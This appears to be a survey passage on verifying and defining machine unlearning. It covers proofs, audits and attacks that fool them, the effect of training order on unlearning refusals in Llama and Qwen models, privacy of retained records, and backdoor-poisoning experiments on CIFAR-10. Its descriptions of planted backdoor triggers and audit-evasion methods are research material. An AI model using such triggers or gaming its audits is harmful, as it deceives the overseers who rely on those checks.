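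The experiments in *zkUnlearner* are very small. On an ordinary desktop processor, proving one training step on 50 records took 0.37 seconds for a linear regression and 0.94 seconds for a neural network with four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs (about 40 parameters). The search for near-copies took another 0.62 seconds. Checking a proof takes 0.2 seconds, and the proof is 192 bytes long however many steps it covers, but proving time grows in proportion to the number of steps. Ten passes through the 60,000 MNIST digits in batches of 50 would be 12,000 steps, which would take over three hours to prove at 0.94 seconds each. That estimate is for the network with four inputs, while each MNIST digit has 784 pixels. *ZK-APEX* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to approximate unlearning, which needs fewer steps than retraining.

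Trusted hardware is an alternative. A protected area of the processor runs a known program on known inputs and signs a statement of what it ran. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system built on Intel's SGX chips. As with cryptographic proofs, the verifier doesn't need to allow for rounding errors, but she must trust the chip and its maker. The signed statement also doesn't show whether the company chose the batches for a dishonest reason.

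### Checks that users can make

Most users will never see a proof or a chip's signature, so researchers have designed checks that only require querying the model. In one kind, which Zhang and colleagues call backdoor verification, users plant marked data. For example, they add a distinctive pattern to some of their pictures and give those pictures a wrong label. A model trained on them learns to give that label whenever the pattern appears. After requesting deletion, the users test the model on more pictures with the pattern. If it still gives the wrong label, the company probably hasn't complied.

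The result is statistical. Suppose a model that kept the marked data gives the planted label 90% of the time, a model that never had it does so 10% of the time, and each answer is independent. If the users ask ten times and accuse the company when at least six answers are the planted label, they will wrongly accuse an honest company in about one in 7,000 audits and miss a dishonest one in about one in 600.

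Planting has to happen before training, so it doesn't help someone who decides later that she wants her data removed. It also deliberately teaches the model mistakes. Two proposals avoid this. *Really Unlearned?* (2024) is for a user who can only query the model and suspects that the company will fine-tune it to pass the test. *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024) relies on a trusted third party with access to the model, and is meant to keep working if the company later fine-tunes or prunes it.

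All of these checks use the model's behaviour as evidence about the company's conduct. That works only as long as the company can't produce the behaviour in some other way. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, show how far apart the two can be, although their aim was to give users better evidence. Their audit score compares the original language model with the unlearned one. For an answer *y* of |*y*| tokens to a question *x*, it is

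*G* = (1/|*y*|) · [ln P_original(*y* | *x*) − ln P_unlearned(*y* | *x*)]

A large *G* means the unlearned model assigns the answer a much lower probability than the original did. The provider passes the audit if *G* is reliably higher for the forget set than for the retain set.

Tiwary and colleagues tested eleven unlearning methods. Three produced too small a difference, so they trained those models further to raise *G* to 6 on the forget set. At that value, each token is on average about 400 times less likely than before. The audit scores rose sharply, as one would expect after training on the quantity the audit measures.

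In the full system, the original model still writes the answers, and the unlearned model filters them. If *G* is too high for a draft, the system rejects it and has the original model try again. A user would see few signs of the deleted data, and the provider could show her an excellent audit score. But the system would fail a procedural specification that required the provider to destroy the original model.

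### How a dishonest provider can pass

Zhang and colleagues found that a company could pass verification while keeping the benefit of the deleted data. The dishonest company does retrain without the deleted records, but at each step it chooses which remaining records to use so that the new model learns much of what it would have learned from the deleted ones. Since every step is genuine, the log passes even if the verifier tolerates no error. The method also passes the test with planted data.

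This is worse for the auditor than the forged logs in the previous section, which a strict enough tolerance could expose. The specification has to prevent it. Zhang and colleagues note that the company can't manipulate the result when every step uses the whole dataset, because it has nothing to choose. If the steps use minibatches, the specification has to state who draws them, as *zkUnlearner* does.

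Tests on a model's answers are easier to fool, because the company controls the answers. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) built an attack that changes a model's responses but not its internal workings. It deceived such tests about 97% of the time. They propose comparing the internal activity of the original and unlearned models instead, which exposed more than 99% of these deceptions. That is a good result against this attack, but a company that knew of the check might alter the model's internal workings too.

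A provider may not need an attack to pass verification. Xue and colleagues point out that a model can pass one test and fail another, so a provider could run several and report only one that the model passed. The specification should therefore set the required evidence before any unlearning request arrives.

### What an honest run can leave behind

A company can also follow the agreed procedure and still keep something the person wanted deleted. One reason is that the procedure removes records, and the same content may be in several. In the scheme of Eisenhofer and colleagues, two people who submit the same photograph have separate records with different identifiers. If one of them asks for deletion, she gets valid proof that her record is gone, but the photograph stays in the training data. A dishonest company could arrange this by re-entering the photograph under an invented user's name.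 Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest that a public log of added data could reveal such repeats, but a repeat might also come from an honest stranger who submitted the same picture, and they leave the problem unsolved. Derived data is even harder to catch. If an employee summarised a customer's complaint and the summary is in the retain set, deleting the complaint won't remove the summary.

Choices the company made by looking at the data can also preserve traces of a deleted record. Suppose the curator announced before publishing her mean that no record could exceed 8, and chose that limit because 8 was her largest record. After the deletion she correctly publishes 4, but readers can still guess from the limit that somebody once gave her an 8. Settings such as the number of training rounds can also carry traces, though usually much fainter ones. Bourtoule and colleagues considered training an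 extra model to weight each shard's vote, but decided against it partly because that model would also have learned from users' data and would sometimes need retraining after a deletion. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recheck every choice that a deletion could have changed, which is thorough but requires a complete list of the choices.

Stored files are the most obvious remnant. The saved parameters that make SISA fast are copies of the model at different stages. When the company deletes a record from the earlier slice of shard B, both saved versions for that shard still reflect that record, so the company has to replace them as well as the model in use. If an audit uses the score of Tiwary and colleagues or the internal comparison of Zhou and colleagues, the company also can't destroy the original model until the audit is over, because both methods need it.

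Chourasia and Shah would forbid all stored working data because they found leaks from hidden state. Their method keeps only the current model and records. It adds noise to every training step, and after a deletion it runs a few more noisy steps on the remaining data until the noise masks the deleted record's influence. For convex losses, the number of extra steps doesn't depend on how many records the company deletes at once.

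### Requests that depend on the model

People may ask for deletion because of what a model has revealed about them. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) shows that SISA can then fail even if the company carries out every step correctly.

In their example, every training record appears twice and there are three shards. Each shard's model is a lookup table that stores the labels of its own records and returns "don't know" for any other record. The majority vote is right when the two copies of a record are in different shards, which happens about two thirds of the time. If everyone whose record is labelled correctly asks for deletion, the only records left are pairs that share a shard. Only one of the three models has the label for each of these pairs, so the system is wrong about all of them. Retraining from scratch would have reassigned the remaining pairs to shards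 at random, and the system would have labelled about two thirds of them correctly.

Gupta and colleagues confirmed the effect with neural networks on three image datasets, where outsiders could see each shard's model. They guessed that each picture was in the shard whose model was most confident about it, then deleted the pictures they had assigned to half of the shards. Retraining would have left those shards' models less accurate than the others half of the time, and SISA's results clearly differed from that rate.

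As with the curator who published one of her records at random, the problem is that the published answers reveal earlier random choices. Gupta and colleagues prove that SISA keeps an approximate guarantee if the company hides those choices by adding differentially private noise to the votes and retrains completely after answering a certain number of questions. The guarantee is too weak to be useful in most realistic settings, but modest noise defeated their attack in their experiments. Methods that make their random choices only after the deletion request arrives avoid this problem.

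However, exact retraining can reveal a deleted record too. In an example from Chourasia and Shah, the model is the sum of the records. Suppose the records are −2, 2 and an unknown record that is either −1 or 1, so the sum equals the unknown record. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative record has it deleted, and if it is positive, everyone with a positive record does. Retraining then gives 2 if the unknown record was −1, and −2 if it was 1. Anyone who knows how people react can therefore work out the deleted record from the final model alone. Neither a check of the procedure nor a comparison with retraining would detect the problem. Chourasia and Shah conclude that deleted records are safe from this only if the company also protects the privacy of the records that remain, so that published models don't prompt deletion requests that reveal so much.

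A company could instead collect all requests for a fixed period, process them together and publish once, so that nobody can respond to an intermediate model. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives the example of Bob, whose personal information the model reveals only after the company has processed the requests. A rule that lets people respond to each new model would have given him a chance to object.

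### What a valid proof is worth

The best argument for judging the procedure is that an auditor doesn't need to know how a model might reveal that it remembers a record. Someone who tests a model has to think of the right question, threshold or attack, and several of the tests in earlier sections missed what a later one found. With SISA, the company rebuilds the shard's model from saved parameters and records that the deleted record never influenced. The auditor can conclude that the deleted record left no trace in that model, even one nobody has thought to look for. This argument assumes that the list of records was complete and that the deletion requests didn't depend on the model, but an auditor can examine those assumptions one at a time.

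Defenders of end-state definitions can answer that the assurance here comes from the argument that the procedure removes a record's influence, and that the proof of execution adds very little. Suppose the curator's model starts at 0 and moves halfway to each training record in turn. On the records 8, 2, 4 and 6, it moves to 4, 3, 3.5 and finally 4.75. To delete the 8, she uses amnesiac unlearning, one of the three methods that Eisenhofer and colleagues implemented. It subtracts the changes that training made directly in response to the deleted record. The 8 moved the model up by 4, so she subtracts 4 and publishes 0.75. Retraining on 2, 4 and 6 would have given 4.25. The three later steps had each halved the effect of the 8, so she should have subtracted only 0.5.

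She could produce a valid cryptographic proof for the 0.75, because it is exactly what the agreed function returns. Eisenhofer and colleagues say that their scheme accepts any unlearning function the parties agree on, and they describe amnesiac unlearning as only approximate. But the proof doesn't show a user whether the function was a good choice. For SISA, she can rely on the argument about what the record never touched. For a method without such an argument, somebody still has to compare the results with retraining.

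## Whether retraining is the right reference

Anyone who compares an unlearned model with a retrained one assumes that retraining gives the right result. Some critics argue that the usual quick unlearning methods can't match a retrained model when developers train in stages. Others argue that matching it can expose people who never asked for deletion.

### The order of training

Developers usually train a language model in several stages, for example on general text, then on instructions, then on refusals of dangerous requests. Training on the same datasets in a different order produces a different model. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) ask whether one deletion method can turn models trained in different orders into the same retrained model.

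They call the goal retrain equivalence and measure it by the average squared distance between two models' predictions on *m* test inputs:

*d*(θᵤ, θᵣ) = (1/*m*) · [‖Pred(θᵤ, *x*₁) − Pred(θᵣ, *x*₁)‖² + … + ‖Pred(θᵤ, *x*ₘ) − Pred(θᵣ, *x*ₘ)‖²]

Here θᵤ is the unlearned model, θᵣ is the retrained one, and Pred(θ, *x*) is the list of numbers that model θ outputs for input *x*. Retrain equivalence holds when *d* is at most a chosen tolerance ε. This definition compares the outputs of two particular models, whereas (ε, δ)-unlearning compares two distributions of parameters.

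Their result covers local methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set. The simplest is gradient ascent, which takes steps that raise the loss on the forget set. Local methods are popular for language models because their running time doesn't depend on the size of the retain set.

A model with two parameters, *a* and *b*, is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose the forget set is one example that requires *a* = 4, and the retain set is one example that requires *a* + *b* = 2. Both parameters start at 0, and each stage of training makes the smallest change that fits its example exactly.

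| Training | (*a*, *b*) after the first stage | (*a*, *b*) after the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set, then retain set | (4, 0) | (3, −1) |
| Retain set, then forget set | (1, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Retain set only (retraining) | (1, 1) | – |

The loss on the forget set is (*a* − 4)², so gradient ascent can change *a* but not *b*. The first model has *b* = −1 and the retrained one has *b* = 1, so gradient ascent can never make them match. With a step size of ½, it moves the first model's *a* from 3 to 2, 0 and −4, doubling the distance from 4 each time. The second model would match the retrained one if its *a* fell from 4 to 1, but it fits the forgotten example perfectly, so the gradient is zero and *a* doesn't move.

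Yu and colleagues prove a general version for linear models with more parameters than training examples. Each stage minimises

‖*X*θ − *y*‖² + μ‖θ − θ_prev‖²

where *X* and *y* are the inputs and answers for that stage, θ_prev is the model from the stage before, and μ sets how strongly training holds the new model near the old one. They train one model on dataset A and then B, and another on B and then A. They prove that after *t* steps of gradient ascent on the same forget set, the distance *d* between the two is at least

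*C* · (1 + ρ)^(2*t*)

where *C* and ρ are positive numbers that depend on the data, the two starting models and the step size. Two models within ε of the same target can be at most 4ε apart, because *d* is a squared distance. Once the gap exceeds 4ε, at least one of them has missed the target, whatever the target is.

### How much depends on many steps

The bound holds only from some step *t*₀ onward. Engineers usually stop gradient ascent early because it soon ruins a model, so they might never reach *t*₀ or see the exponential growth. But the proof also shows that some of the difference between the two models lies in directions in which the forget set's gradients are always zero. Like *b* in the example, that part never changes, so gradient ascent misses the target however long it runs.

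This argument is about linear models. In a neural network, the gradients change direction as the parameters move, so they may reach directions they couldn't at the start. But Radić and colleagues' result about discarded information covers any algorithm that receives only the trained model and the forget set, whether or not it uses gradients.

The median has the same problem as the curator's mean. Suppose she takes the lower of the two middle records when the number of records is even. The datasets 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 1, 4, 5, 7, 9 both have a median of 5. After the 9 is removed, the median should be 3 in the first case and 4 in the second. A forget-only algorithm can't tell the two cases apart, so it will be wrong at least half the time on at least one of them. For support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible margin, Radić and colleagues prove that no useful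 forget-only algorithm can meet any fixed ε on every dataset, even when only one example must be forgotten.

*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) makes a related argument about methods that have a guarantee but don't use the model's training history. If such a method takes a fixed number of steps and works from any starting model, it should also work from a poor one, and would then need about as many steps as retraining. This assumes that getting close to the original performance takes about as long as reaching it. The paper presents the result as a tension, not a strict impossibility.

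### Four orders of the same four datasets

Yu and colleagues tested whether training order matters within a few steps in real networks. They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, on 4,000 general instructions, the 4,000 TOFU questions about invented authors, 8,000 maths problems and 4,500 refusals of unsafe requests. They kept the first three datasets in the same order and put the refusals first, second, third or last. They then tried to unlearn the refusals in one pass through them, using gradient ascent or one of two gentler variants, NPO and SimNPO.

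For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average log-probability of refusal phrases fell by these amounts:

| Position of the refusals in training | Gradient ascent | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Second | 7.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Third | 8.2 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Last | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A drop of 2.9 makes a typical refusal about 18 times less likely, and a drop of 14.9 makes it almost 3 million times less likely. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, refusals were hardest to remove when the model had learned them last. Gradient ascent on the largest Qwen model made refusals learned last more than twice as likely on average.

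Side effects also varied between orders, and for the two largest models the change in accuracy on maths problems differed by more than 20 percentage points. Some pairs of Llama models made nearly identical predictions before unlearning but still diverged. When Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment on the smallest Qwen model with four random seeds, the results for each order were similar at first but varied more after a few steps, so chance accounts for some of the later differences.

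They also tested whether unlearning one wording of an answer removes other wordings. They taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model two compliant replies and a refusal for each of 40 unsafe prompts, in all six orders, and then unlearned one of the compliant replies. The targeted reply became less likely in all six orders, but the other compliant reply became less likely only in the two orders where the model had learned the targeted reply first.

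Yu and colleagues didn't train a reference model without the refusals, so nobody knows which order produced the version closest to one. But the other three datasets always came in the same order, so all four versions of a model shared one target, apart from random variation, and versions that end up far apart can't all be close to it.

If the retained datasets had come in a different order, the target would have been different. The formal definitions allow for this because they hold the training algorithm fixed, including the order of its stages. An outsider who has the data but doesn't know the order can't tell which target applies.

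Yu and colleagues conclude that for models trained in stages, no unlearning method can ignore the training history, use only gradients from the forget set, and still match retraining. Their result doesn't cover methods that use the retain set, prepare for deletion during training, or rely on stronger access to the model or data, such as SISA and certified removal. They suggest that researchers should reconsider the definition of unlearning when the training history is unavailable.

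Yoon and colleagues would keep the definition. They argue that a goal can be right even if it is hard to reach, and that replacing it with an easier one hides what a developer is promising. A developer who can't retrain should justify a substitute reference or say that the aim is something else, such as keeping the model from disclosing certain material. Their case is stronger because the experiments don't show that the retrained model is a bad target.

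### Exposing people who stayed

*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) objects to retraining as the target because matching its result can reveal other people's records. Suppose a curator publishes the median of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, which is 5, and the owner of the 9 then withdraws. If the curator uses the lower of the two middle records, the new median is 3, which is somebody else's record. If the curator averages them instead, the new median is 4, and anyone who remembers the 5 can work out that the other record is 2 × 4 − 5 = 3.

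Cohen, Kohen and colleagues accept the risk that the old and new results together reveal the deleted record, because the person who withdraws can weigh that risk first. The owner of the 3 has no such choice. This example could be dismissed because an exact median protects privacy poorly even before any deletion, as the first one had already published somebody's 5. To answer this objection, they construct a task that a differentially private algorithm can perform on any fixed dataset. They prove that if the curator keeps performing it accurately as records leave, an attacker can reconstruct almost all the remaining records by deleting a few of his own. The number of deletions he needs must grow with the dataset, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly. He needs more if the original task has stricter privacy settings.

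The idea is easiest to see in an earlier version of the attack, in which each record is a whole number from 1 to *n*. The curator reports how many of these numbers have a frequency that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. One record can change this answer by at most 1, so a little noise is enough to hide any one person.

Suppose *n* is 4 and two honest people hold a 2 and a 3. The attacker has 12 copies of each number, so the totals for 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 12, 13, 13 and 12. None leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the answer is 0. To find out how many honest records are a 1 or a 2, he deletes two of his copies of each. The totals become 10, 11, 13 and 12. Only 11 leaves a remainder of 2, so the answer is 1. Deleting one more copy of each restores the original remainders, and he can then ask about another group.

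If the answers are noisy, he asks about *n* overlapping groups and combines the results. By an earlier theorem, he recovers almost all the honest records unless the typical error is at least on the order of √*n*. This version requires about 3*n*² records of his own. In the final version, his records are blank markers, and the number of markers determines which batch of preset questions the curator has to answer. He needs far fewer records in this version because deleting a few markers moves her on to the next batch.

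Cohen, Kohen and colleagues simulated an attack on k-means with two groups of points on a line. Suppose one group is 1, 2 and 6, with its centre at 3, and the other is 8, 9 and 16, with its centre at 11. The attacker deletes his own point, 16, which moves the second centre to 8.5. The 6 is now closer to that centre, so it changes groups and the first centre moves to 1.5. If the attacker knows that the first group had three points and lost one, he can compute the lost point as 3 × 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 6. In the simulations, he often didn't need to be told the group sizes, because only certain whole numbers fitted the published centres. He recovered other people's points several times in a run.

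Classifiers show signs of the same problem. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* reports that one membership inference attack recognised retained examples up to 11.13% more accurately after unlearning than before. It also cites a "privacy onion" effect, in which removing the records most vulnerable to an attack leaves a new layer of records vulnerable. Full retraining wouldn't prevent this.

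### Other things to compare with

Several definitions instead compare the real world, in which Alice hands over her data and later has it deleted, with a hypothetical one in which she never took part.

The strictest definition is the one for honest collectors by Garg and colleagues, which Cohen, Kohen and colleagues call deletion-as-compliance. It covers what other people have seen as well as the collector's memory, so retraining usually fails it, because retraining can't change what people saw before the deletion. Garg and colleagues prove that a collector can meet the definition, up to a small error, by updating its model exactly and never showing it to anyone. They also offer a conditional version for a collector that passes data to others, such as a storage company that rents its disks, if those others honor deletions themselves.

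Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, point out that this definition rules out a public bulletin board, because Alice's posts would have to stay hidden from everyone even if she never asked for their deletion. Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, drop the secrecy requirement. Cohen, Smith and colleagues describe Godin and Lamontagne's definition as requiring only that someone could reconstruct the collector's memory from what other people have seen. That lets a bulletin board keep Alice's posts forever if it has a record that somebody read them.

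Cohen, Smith and colleagues propose deletion-as-control, which lets the collector use Alice's data freely until she asks for deletion. In their hypothetical world, Alice is absent but everyone else sends the collector the same messages as before. If Bob copied one of her posts, his copy stays. Let *R* be the random numbers the collector used. The definition requires a way to choose substitute random numbers *R*′ that meets two conditions:

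- *R*′ has the same distribution as *R*, within ε and δ.
- Rerunning the collector with *R*′ and only the other people's messages gives the same final memory, except with probability at most δ.

The collector can then plausibly explain its memory without involving Alice. Suppose the curator with the records 2, 4, 6 and 8 added noise with σ = 10 to their mean of 5. She drew 0.3, published 5.3 and erased the records. Without the 8, the mean would have been 4, and she would have needed to draw 1.3 to publish the same number. The two draws are almost equally likely, so she can leave the 5.3 in place. Thudi and colleagues object to definitions that let a company do nothing, but Cohen, Smith and colleagues reply that there is little to remove if a person hardly influenced the result.

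The guarantee is for individuals, and it weakens in proportion to the number of people who leave together. If everyone withdraws, the curator may still have a useful model, whereas retraining on no data would give her a useless one. Retraining satisfies deletion-as-control if her storage keeps no trace of deleted records. Some common databases do keep a trace, because they mark a deleted entry's place instead of clearing it. But deletion-as-control also lets her publish the 3 after the 9 leaves, so it doesn't protect the people who stay.

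Cohen, Kohen and colleagues wrote their own definition to protect them. Let *A*(*D*) be the first published result, *y*₁ to *y*ₖ the deleted records, and *A*(*D*, *y*₁) the result after the first deletion. There must be a program Sim, called a simulator, such that for every dataset and every choice of up to *k* records,

Sim(*A*(*D*), *y*₁, …, *y*ₖ) ≈ (*A*(*D*), *A*(*D*, *y*₁), …, *A*(*D*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₖ))

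where ≈ means that the two sides have similar distributions. If a program can produce all the later results from the first one and the deleted records, those results reveal nothing more about anyone else. Stronger versions let an attacker choose which records to delete after seeing each result.

A sum passes because, if the curator publishes 20 and then deletes the 8, Sim can compute the new sum, 12, from those two numbers. The median fails because a published median of 5 and a deleted value of 9 don't determine whether the next median is 3 or 4.

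Sim has the same information as a forget-only method. If that information is enough to compute the retrained result, publishing the result is safe for the people who stay. Otherwise, the result depends on something else about their records, and publishing it reveals some of that. Gradient ascent on the forget set uses only the information Sim has, so it passes this test when the original parameters are already public, but it can fail to reach the retrained model for the same reason.

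| Definition | What it compares | Examples it allows | Does perfect retraining satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion-as-compliance (Garg and colleagues) | The collector's memory and what others saw, with and without Alice | Private file storage, but not bulletin boards or exact sums | Only if others never see results that depend on Alice |
| Godin and Lamontagne | The collector's memory and what others saw | Bulletin boards, even some that keep deleted posts | Yes |
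| Deletion-as-control (Cohen, Smith and colleagues) | The collector's memory, with and without Alice, given the same messages from others | Bulletin boards and differentially private models that never change | Yes, if storage leaves no trace |
| Protection of undeleted data (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues) | The published results and a simulation from the first result and the deleted records | Bulletin boards and exact sums, but not exact medians | For sums but not for medians |

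The last definition doesn't require any forgetting, because a curator who publishes a median once and ignores every deletion request satisfies it. It therefore needs a second requirement alongside it. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) proposes two separate guarantees, that answers stay consistent with the surviving data and that the series of releases reveals little about any individual.

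A noisy sum can come close to both. The curator adds noise once, publishes the result, and subtracts each deleted record exactly. The original noise still protects the people who stay, and the error doesn't grow with the number of deletions. Hiding the deleted records as well would require error that grows at least logarithmically with the number of deletions.

### What the objections count against

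The dependence on training order is a weakness of local methods, not of retraining as a reference. It is also a problem for procedural specifications. If a regulator required one pass of gradient ascent on the forget set, all four versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model would meet the requirement, even though refusals became 18 times less likely in one and millions of times less likely in another.

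The exposure of other people counts against retraining as a reference, at least when the company publishes each new result. Specifying a procedure instead of an end state wouldn't help, since a curator who recomputes the median as instructed still publishes the 3. A different end-state reference wouldn't help either if it also required accurate answers about the remaining records after every deletion, because the reconstruction theorem applies to any algorithm that gives such answers. Less accurate answers or fewer releases would reduce the exposure.

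Every end-state specification that examines one release at a time can also miss data that two releases reveal together. In a decimal version of an example from Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, a curator first publishes a random digit, say 7. When someone asks her to delete an 8, she adds it to the 7, drops the tens digit and publishes 5. Each published digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, whatever the data, so an inspector who looks at either one alone will find nothing wrong. Anyone who has both can recover the 8. If the curator adds a randomly chosen remaining record instead, the two digits reveal the data of someone who never asked for deletion.

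## Removing data versus removing a behaviour

If a photographer asks a company to delete her twenty cat photos, the company can comply fully and still have a model that recognises cats. A developer who wants the model to stop recognising cats has to remove what it learned from every cat photo in the training data, including photos she hasn't found. A model retrained without the twenty photos is therefore the right target for the photographer's request, but it is no use to the developer.

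### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish training, which lowers a model's loss on a finite set of examples, from learning, which also lowers the loss on new examples of the same kind. A model that merely memorises its training examples doesn't learn in this sense. They use "untraining" for reversing the effect of particular examples, and reserve "unlearning" for removing what the model learned about the whole category those examples represent. Other researchers want to reserve "unlearning" for the first task, so "data deletion" and "behaviour removal" are less ambiguous names for the two tasks.

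Their definition of untraining is the (ε, δ) definition, whose target is a model trained without the forget set, *A*(*D*∖*F*). For unlearning, let *G* be the full set of examples in *D* that show the unwanted behaviour, and let *F* be a representative part of *G*. The algorithm *U* succeeds if

*U*(*A*(*D*), *F*, *D*) ≈ *A*(*D*∖*G*)

where ≈ means that the two sides have nearly the same distribution. The algorithm receives only *F* as its forget set, but it has to match a model trained without any of *G*. Triantafillou and colleagues offer this as a sketch and leave open how to measure closeness, which could again be with ε and δ.

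Suppose 500 documents in the training data explain how to pick locks, and a developer has found 20 of them. For data deletion, the target is a model trained on everything except those 20. It will explain lock-picking about as well as before, because it has still been trained on the other 480. For behaviour removal, the target is a model trained on none of the 500. The two targets are the same if she finds all 500. If she has only 20, the algorithm must generalise from them to the rest, but the 20 aren't enough to determine which other documents count. They might be examples of lock-picking, of burglary or of everything locksmiths do.

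The effect of deleting data depends on how much the model relied on the deleted examples. An example's memorisation score measures how much more often the model gets that example right when it was in the training data. Its cross-influence measures the same difference for another example, such as a second photo. If both are low, deletion changes little. If only the memorisation score is high, as with a photo of a cat mislabeled "chair", deletion affects the model's answer on that example but has little effect on others. If both are high, the model also gets worse at examples that nobody asked to delete.

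If the forget set contains only examples the model hasn't memorised, the right way to delete them is to leave the model unchanged. Removing the behaviour they represent could still require a large change. The contrast is sharper for a differentially private model, which needs no change when someone withdraws a single training photo. The same model may recognise cats very well, and a developer would have to alter it substantially to remove that ability.

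The tests differ too. A membership inference attack might find no sign that the 20 documents were in the training data, which is good evidence of data deletion, while the model still explains how to pick locks.

In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built datasets in which each example to be forgotten had close variants, such as altered images or paraphrased questions. Most unlearning methods left the forgotten content recoverable, and so did retraining from scratch. They conclude that these methods fail to remove an example's full influence. But retraining can't fail if unlearning is defined as matching a retrained model, so their results are better read as showing that deleting data doesn't remove what the model also learns from similar examples.

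### When a developer finds only some of the bad data

The clearest experimental evidence comes from corrupted training data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) consider a developer who learns that somebody has tampered with her data but can identify only a sample of the affected examples. Her target is *A*(*D*∖*G*), a model trained without any of the tampered examples *G*.

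In one test they poisoned 500 of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10. They turned a few pixels white in the bottom right corner of each and changed its label to one fixed class, so that the model learned to give that label to any picture with the patch. They then gave each unlearning method between 10% and 100% of the poisoned pictures and measured the unlearned model's accuracy on new pictures with the patch.

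Retraining without the identified pictures did not help when the developer had found less than 80% of the poisoned ones. The model still learned the same behaviour from the hundred or more that remained. Methods that fine-tune on the remaining data also did badly, because that data still contained poisoned pictures.

One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), did work with only 10% of the poisoned pictures. It shrinks the parameters that matter much more to the forget set than to the rest of the data. SSD removed the effect of the patch, but accuracy on other pictures fell by about nine percentage points. In a second test, Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and dogs, and SSD did not help. They suggest that a few parameters linked the white patch to the wrong label, whereas the confusion between cats and dogs was spread over many. Retraining improved steadily on this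 test as the developer found more of the swapped labels.

Goel and colleagues point out that this is partly a statistical problem, while data deletion is mainly a computational one. A developer with unlimited computing power could delete listed examples by retraining, but she couldn't retrain without *G* if she didn't know what was in it. Results from learning theory suggest that a small sample of subtle manipulations may not be enough to find the others.

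Sometimes the person doing the unlearning has none of the original training data. In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) instead use a small set of new examples with the same kind of corruption. They fine-tune the model on these to make the fault worse, record how the parameters change, and subtract a multiple of that change from the original model.

### Abilities with no obvious source

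With poisoned pictures, *G* exists even if nobody can list it. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that some abilities have no natural *G*. A vision model could learn to detect edges from almost any photograph, so there is no particular subset of the data to leave out. They exclude such abilities from their definition and say that removing them may require a different definition.

Hacking may be more like edge detection than like a white patch. The Chinese company Moonshot says that cutting hacking data before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro reduced the model's hacking skills (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). But a model can probably learn a good deal of hacking from ordinary programming. If so, a *G* large enough to remove the ability altogether would also remove much of the model's programming skill.

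Developers can approximate *A*(*D*∖*G*) by filtering documents before training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained models on data without documents that might contain dual-use knowledge. Its strong filter, a blocklist, removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from the final stage. A model like this is a useful reference for behaviour removal, though whoever writes the blocklist decides what *G* is.

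Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, avoid asking which examples taught the model what. They describe the unwanted material by a probability distribution *p*₁ and the material to keep by another, *p*₂. The developer deletes examples until the distribution of what is left, *p*, satisfies

KL(*p*₁ ‖ *p*) ≥ α and KL(*p*₂ ‖ *p*) ≤ ε

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the second distribution describes data from the first. The edited data must describe the unwanted material badly and the rest well. Allouah and colleagues prove that these limits also bound how much worse a model trained on the edited data predicts each kind of material, apart from a correction for differences in the inputs.

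Suppose the unwanted records follow a bell curve centred on 8 and the others one centred on 4, both with a standard deviation of 2. For such curves, KL is the squared distance between the centres divided by twice the variance. If the edited data centre on 4, α can be as high as 16/8 = 2 while ε is zero. To reach an α of 4.5, the developer has to move the centre to 2, which raises ε to 0.5. This goes further than removing every unwanted record, which would leave the data centred on 4. The definition allows this because it sets a minimum distance from the unwanted material but no maximum, whereas moving past 4 would be an error if the result were judged against a retrained reference.

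Allouah and colleagues also studied which examples to delete first. To halve a classifier's accuracy on cats, they had to remove 80% of the cat pictures when they chose at random, but only 50% when they started with those least like the other pictures. Even with the better rule, much of a behaviour can survive when a developer deletes only a small part of its source.

### What WMDP and RWKU measure

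Developers who worry about weapons usually start with an ability they want to remove rather than a list of documents. For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. To avoid publishing dangerous information, they asked about related knowledge, such as precursors and components. The public version has 3,668 questions, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026). An unlearning method does well if the model's accuracy on these questions falls towards 25%, the result of guessing among four answers, while its scores on general tests stay about the same.

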